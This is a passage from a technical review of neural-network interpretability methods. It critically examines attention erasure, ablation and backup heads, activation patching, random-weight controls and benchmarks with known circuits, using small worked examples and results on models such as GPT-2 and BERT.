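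A stable circuit can behave very differently from the model. On a set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 image classifier was right only 7% of the time, while the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it may be one if the goal is to classify images. But they built a separate circuit for each class and tested it only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on the crocodiles. An explanation of ResNet-101 would have to account for its mistakes on these photographs, and circuits that classify the photographs correctly don't do that.

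## Interventions that test what the model relies on

Running circuits A and B alone led to different conclusions about GPT-2 than removing them did, because the result of an intervention depends on exactly what researchers change. The tests in this section are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, and the last two check the explanation method instead of the model.

| Test | If the test succeeds | If it fails | How it can mislead |
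|---|---|---|---|
| Erase or shift attention weights | The output depends on how the model divides its attention | This particular change did not matter | Other positions may hold the same information |
| Remove a component | The output depends on something the component supplies | The model can manage without it | A backup may take over, or the removal may disrupt other parts |
| Insert a value from another input | The output depends on the difference between the two values | The two values are interchangeable here | The new value may activate an unused pathway |
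| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network | The finding depends on training | The method may find the same thing in any network | Several trained mechanisms can all pass |
| Use a network with a known mechanism | The method can find mechanisms of this kind | The method is unreliable even when the answer is known | Planted mechanisms may differ from learned ones |

### Erasing attention weights

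Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of a trained classifier's attention weights to zero, scaled up the others so that they still added up to one, and reran only the part of the model after the attention layer. Unlike Jain and Wallace in their search, they chose the changes without regard to the result. They also asked the more modest question of whether large weights mark the hidden states that matter to that later part of the model, however the encoder produced those states.

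A little algebra shows why a large weight might not matter. Let S be the weighted sum in the movie classifier. Erasing position t and rescaling the other weights changes S by

a_t / (1 − a_t) × (S − c_t)

The change depends on both the weight a_t and how far the position's contribution c_t is from S. Suppose the review has weights of 0.6 on "superb", 0.3 on "pleasant" and 0.1 on "slow", with contributions of 3, 1 and −1. Then S is 2.0, and erasing "superb" changes it by 1.5 × (2 − 3) = −1.5. The score falls from 0.88 to 0.62, which still counts as positive. If the contributions are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 instead, erasing "superb" lowers the score by less than 0.01, even though "superb" supplied about 60% of the sum.

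Serrano and Smith found that erasing the position with the largest attention weight usually changed a classifier's output more than erasing a random one. But the difference was often close to zero even when the two weights were 0.4 apart, and in most texts erasing the top position didn't change the decision. This surprised them because some of the models attended to whole sentences, and there were usually ten or fewer per text.

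They counted how many attention weights they had to erase, starting with the largest, to change a decision. They then repeated the count in order of gradient, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on more than half of the texts. Attention weights therefore seem to be a noisy guide to importance, better than chance but worse than gradients, which are easily available. Even when erasing a state doesn't change the decision, that state may have contributed to it, as "superb" does in the example.

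### Shifting attention in a language model

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tests whether language models work better when they attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Some researchers think these function tokens help models carry context through a sentence. The experimenters added a constant δ to the attention score of every function token, in every head and layer, before applying softmax. With δ = 2, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%.

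GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not get significantly better at using context at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

The paper concludes that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain rather than how much attention they receive. In support, it reports that inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than inserting random words. But in these models, later positions can read a comma's hidden state only through attention, so a comma that received no attention could not help. The experiment is better evidence that extra attention to function tokens is useless than that attention to them is unimportant, since the models may already give them enough.

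The null result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to unfavoured tokens by about 7.4. A rise of only 16% to 24% suggests that function tokens already had most of the weight, or that later layers offset the increase. The experimenters confirmed the rise only for tokens five positions back, but they tested the models' behaviour at distances of up to 95.

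Another of the paper's arguments seems to be backwards. Average attention falls faster with distance in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B. When the models had to recall a fact from 80 tokens back, LLaMA ranked the right name above three distractors in 58.5% of trials and OPT in 84.0%. The paper calls this the opposite of what fading attention would lead us to expect, but LLaMA should do worse if fading attention harms recall. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't settle whether it does.

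*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) argues that nobody can change attention in isolation, an objection that applies to this experiment too. The paper starts from a philosophical account of causal explanation that requires "surgical" interventions, which change one thing without disturbing the other possible causes of the result.

Because attention weights add up to one, researchers can't raise one token's weight without lowering others, and either change might affect the output. The function-token experiment therefore can't isolate one token's weight, and its result is about shifting weight between tokens. The push in the first layer also altered the vectors from which later layers computed their own weights, but those changes are effects of the intervention and don't make it less surgical.

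### Comparing attention with the effect of a patch

Researchers can also check whether a model's weights predict the effects of patching, without changing the weights. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer to sort elliptic curves, a type of equation from number theory, into two classes. The model receives 128 numbers for each curve, and the numbers at prime positions determine the rest. To measure the effect of a position, Konda ran the model on a curve from one class, replaced the vector at that position with the one from a curve in the other class, and measured how far the output moved towards the other curve's output.

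Position 31 had the largest effect, at 3.4% of the distance between the two outputs, but it received less than 1% of the weight in the attention head that Konda used for comparison. Position 11 received the most attention, 10.1%, but had an effect of less than 1%. The attention weights did match the broad pattern of effects, as they tended to be higher at prime positions, and seven of the ten positions with the largest effects were prime.

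The comparison covers only one of the four heads in the first layer, so another head may read position 31. Effects this small may also be too noisy to rank positions reliably. Konda found that the input weights of the neuron that best separates the classes closely follow a known formula, in which the weight of each prime p is proportional to log p / p. The formula gives 11 about twice the weight of 31, whereas the patching results rank position 31 above position 11.

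A head's attention pattern can suggest the opposite of the head's actual effect. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines 180 small transformers that could handle new inputs by a rule based on nesting or by a simpler linear rule. Some had heads whose attention followed the nesting. When the researchers made all the attention weights equal, models with one type of these heads followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but models with another type followed it more.

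### Backup components

Ablation is more drastic than shifting attention weights. Kadem and Zheng recount that in 2019 Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most removals made little difference to performance. This result does not show that most of the heads go unused.

In their study of the name task, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 that take over when researchers remove the heads that normally supply the name. McGrath and colleagues described a similar response in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), where later layers make up for the loss of an earlier one.

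Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to the score for "Mary" while a backup head adds nothing. When researchers remove the first head, the backup adds 2.5 points, so the score falls by only 0.5. The backup makes the first head look unimportant, even though that head supplied all 3 points in the original run.

One remedy is to remove the first head while holding the backup at its original value of zero. The score for "Mary" then falls by the full 3 points. This run is artificial, because the backup would normally respond to the removal, but it correctly measures what the first head contributed in the original run.

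Researchers can also remove two components together when each may compensate for the loss of the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites a neuroscience example, in which Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced a brain region that mice use to plan movements. When they silenced it on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mice had to move. Each side could apparently restore the other. In a neural network, though, researchers rarely know which components compensate for each other, and there are many pairs to test. The 144 attention heads in BERT form 10,296 pairs. The amount of compensation also varies between inputs, so a pair that matters on one text may not matter on another.

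Researchers can also misread a large effect. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. Sudden silencing seems to disturb other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one. Similarly, when removing part of a network damages the output, the output must depend on something that part supplies, but that part might not perform the computation researchers attribute to it.

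### Telling two routes apart

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny network to show which interventions can distinguish between rival circuits. The input X is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A OR B

The three candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, and both together. A common test sets everything outside a circuit to zero and checks whether the circuit still produces the right output. All three pass, so the test can't distinguish them. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify the right one either, because A and B have identical roles.

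If we give the network the input 0 but set A to 1, the output becomes 1. If B alone were the circuit, the output would be 0, since B is still 0, so that claim is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result.

This works like the input (0, 1) that distinguished f from g, except that it changes a value inside the network. It is a stronger test than keeping or deleting whole circuits, because each candidate has to predict what happens when the other candidates' components take new values. Choosing the right values was easy here because both routes were known in advance. In a large network, most of the difficulty is in finding interventions that distinguish the candidates.

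### Whether neurons carry information about the question

Setting a component to zero also doesn't show whether it carries information about the particular input. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons made the language model Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar", while removing 18 random neurons made little difference. Yavuz (2026) examined how much such results can establish in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using smaller models and different neurons.

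Yavuz worked with groups of 12 neurons from the models' feed-forward blocks. A group of 12 has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, so all of them could be tested. Yavuz measured success by the margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two capitals, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect. Setting them all to zero reduced the margin between the two answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons still reduced the margin by 24%. Alone, these results would suggest that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

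But when Yavuz replaced these neurons' values with values from questions about other capitals, the margin changed by about 1% at most. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question. A typical value had a magnitude of 2.53, and a neuron typically differed from its own average by only 0.12. The model needs these neurons to be active, but there is no sign that they carry information about which capital is right. They might still carry information about something all the questions share, such as their two-option format.

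A second experiment used questions that take two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, one has to identify Simba first and then his father's killer, Scar. Yavuz ran each model on the first step alone, stored the values of 12 neurons at the last position, and inserted them into the model's run on the full question. This made Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B each prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 10 of 11 cases, and Gemma-3-1B in 8 of 10. Inserting values for randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

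In this experiment, the effect depended on the values patched in as well as on the choice of neurons. The patch typically raised the intermediate answer's score by about 4 points and lowered the right answer's score. Patching in values from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, by roughly half as much, so part of the effect is general disruption. Yavuz does not claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

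Changing the model's answer rarely required patching all 12 neurons. The smallest subset that was enough ranged from one neuron to eight. Among the cases where patching all 12 changed the answer, Yavuz found two subsets that shared no neurons and were each enough to change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

These subsets could arise because the neurons' effects simply add up, rather than because the model has separate routes to the same answer. Suppose patching any one of six neurons lowers the margin by 1 point. If the margin is 2.5, patching any three changes the answer, so the six neurons can be split into two separate groups that each change it. If the margin is 4.5, changing the answer takes five neurons, and any two groups of five must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, and only the model's initial confidence differs.

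Yavuz's results fit this account fairly well. The neurons' effects were roughly additive. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 points, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and presents the pattern as exploratory.

The models are also small, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, and each answered at most 11 of the two-step questions that Yavuz analysed. The selection method favours neurons with large individual effects, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their effect on the scores and did not check what the models would have written. These details do not affect the main lesson from the first experiment, which is that a group of neurons can do much better than random neurons in a removal test without carrying any detectable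 information about the question.

### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Sometimes a patch changes the output exactly as predicted, but for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) for methods that patch only one direction in a component's output. Researchers use these methods when a component may carry several kinds of information at once.

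A small network shows how such a patch can mislead. It computes three hidden values from an input x and combines two of them:

h_1 = x, h_2 = 0, h_3 = x

output = 2h_2 + h_3

The output does not depend on h_1. It could change with h_2, but h_2 is always zero, so the network relies only on h_3 and its output is always x.

Suppose we run the network on x = −1 and patch the direction in which h_1 and h_2 increase together. The sum h_1 + h_2 is −1 in this run and 1 in a run with x = 1, so the patch adds 1 to both h_1 and h_2 to make up the difference of 2. This gives h_1 = 0, h_2 = 1 and h_3 = −1, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1.

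That is the output for x = 1, but the patch produced it by taking information from h_1, which the output ignores, and delivering it through h_2, which is dormant in normal use. The result can therefore be mistaken for evidence that the patch found where the network stores x. Replacing both values in full exposes the error, because they become 1 and 0 and the output stays at −1. Researchers should suspect a dormant pathway when patching part of a component has more effect than patching all of it.

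Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed a leading method of this kind, argued in a 2024 reply that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

Even given the reply, the patch in the small network gives a false account of what the network uses. But the reply does make it harder to dismiss a patch in a real model just because part of its direction has no effect on the output. Critics also need to show that the other part is dormant, and a pathway that is inactive during the name task may be active on other inputs.

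### Untrained networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches, and it found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed related to the emotions in the photographs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining neural networks need a similar control. Researchers should run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies, and k of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

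p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

With 20 copies, none of which does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's hidden states. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was favourable. But they weren't significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This is possible because even random weights give different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words are common in favourable reviews.

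Other properties passed the test. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from hidden states in Pythia 160M. The vectors for the names, before any processing, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Randomising the later layers while keeping these vectors reduced the figure to about 38% by the last layer. In the final layers, probes did significantly better on the trained model than on the randomised version, which suggests that the model had learned to add information about location.

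The control separates what a network learned to compute from what its input already contains, but it is a low standard, as the paper says. It can't distinguish between two circuits in a trained network if neither would appear in a random one. Passing it also doesn't show that the network uses the property a probe found.

The paper tests the control only on probes. Applying it to circuits raises another problem, because a network with random weights can't do the name task, so there is no successful behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. If a search still finds a circuit in that network that does the task, the search must have created the ability, which is the worry about circuits A and B.

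### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can test a method more directly on a network whose mechanism they already know. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that each contain a specified circuit, and four tasks with previously published circuits in ordinary trained models.

The study was meant to test whether the usual score for circuits can identify a good one. To compute the score, researchers replace everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output probabilities then match the full model's. Circuit researchers call this match faithfulness, using the word in a looser sense.

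Geng and colleagues took each known circuit, swapped some of its parts for others, and compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the full model's answer more often on 100 new prompts, with the parts outside the circuit set to values from other prompts. For the greater-than task, they counted correct answers instead. They then checked which circuit in each pair the score rated as better.

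The score could fail badly when it used zeros for the missing parts. In one InterpBench network, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered version. In those cases, the higher-ranked circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The error rate for the same comparisons was 1.1% with values from other prompts and zero with averages. But averages did worse than zeros on the name task in GPT-2, where the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 33.9% of such comparisons with averages and 3.9% with zeros.

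The score also misranked circuits found by automated searches. On the four tasks in ordinary models, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method, even with values from other prompts. A more powerful search would not correct this, because it would still reject some of the better circuits based on their scores.

Many of the errors are small. For the altered circuits in ordinary models, the median loss was 1 percentage point when the replacement values came from other prompts. Each of the 100 test prompts ran with three sets of these values, so a 1-point loss is about three answers in 300, and some of these errors could be due to chance. When the replacement values were zeros, the median loss was 14 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

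Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the conditions under which the circuits run. The parts a circuit keeps still receive signals from the parts the researchers replaced, and the replacements disrupt some circuits more than others. To test this, they selected 100 errors and restored some of the original signals around both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that, when restored, gave the better circuit the better score, and this also held on new prompts. They acknowledge that the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, so they don't propose this as a better score.

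"Better" in this study also means better at reproducing answers, not closer to the right mechanism. In the InterpBench networks, circuits generally matched the model's behaviour less well as Geng and colleagues replaced more of the planted parts, so behaviour was a reasonable guide to the mechanism. Circuits A and B show that it is a poorer guide in GPT-2.
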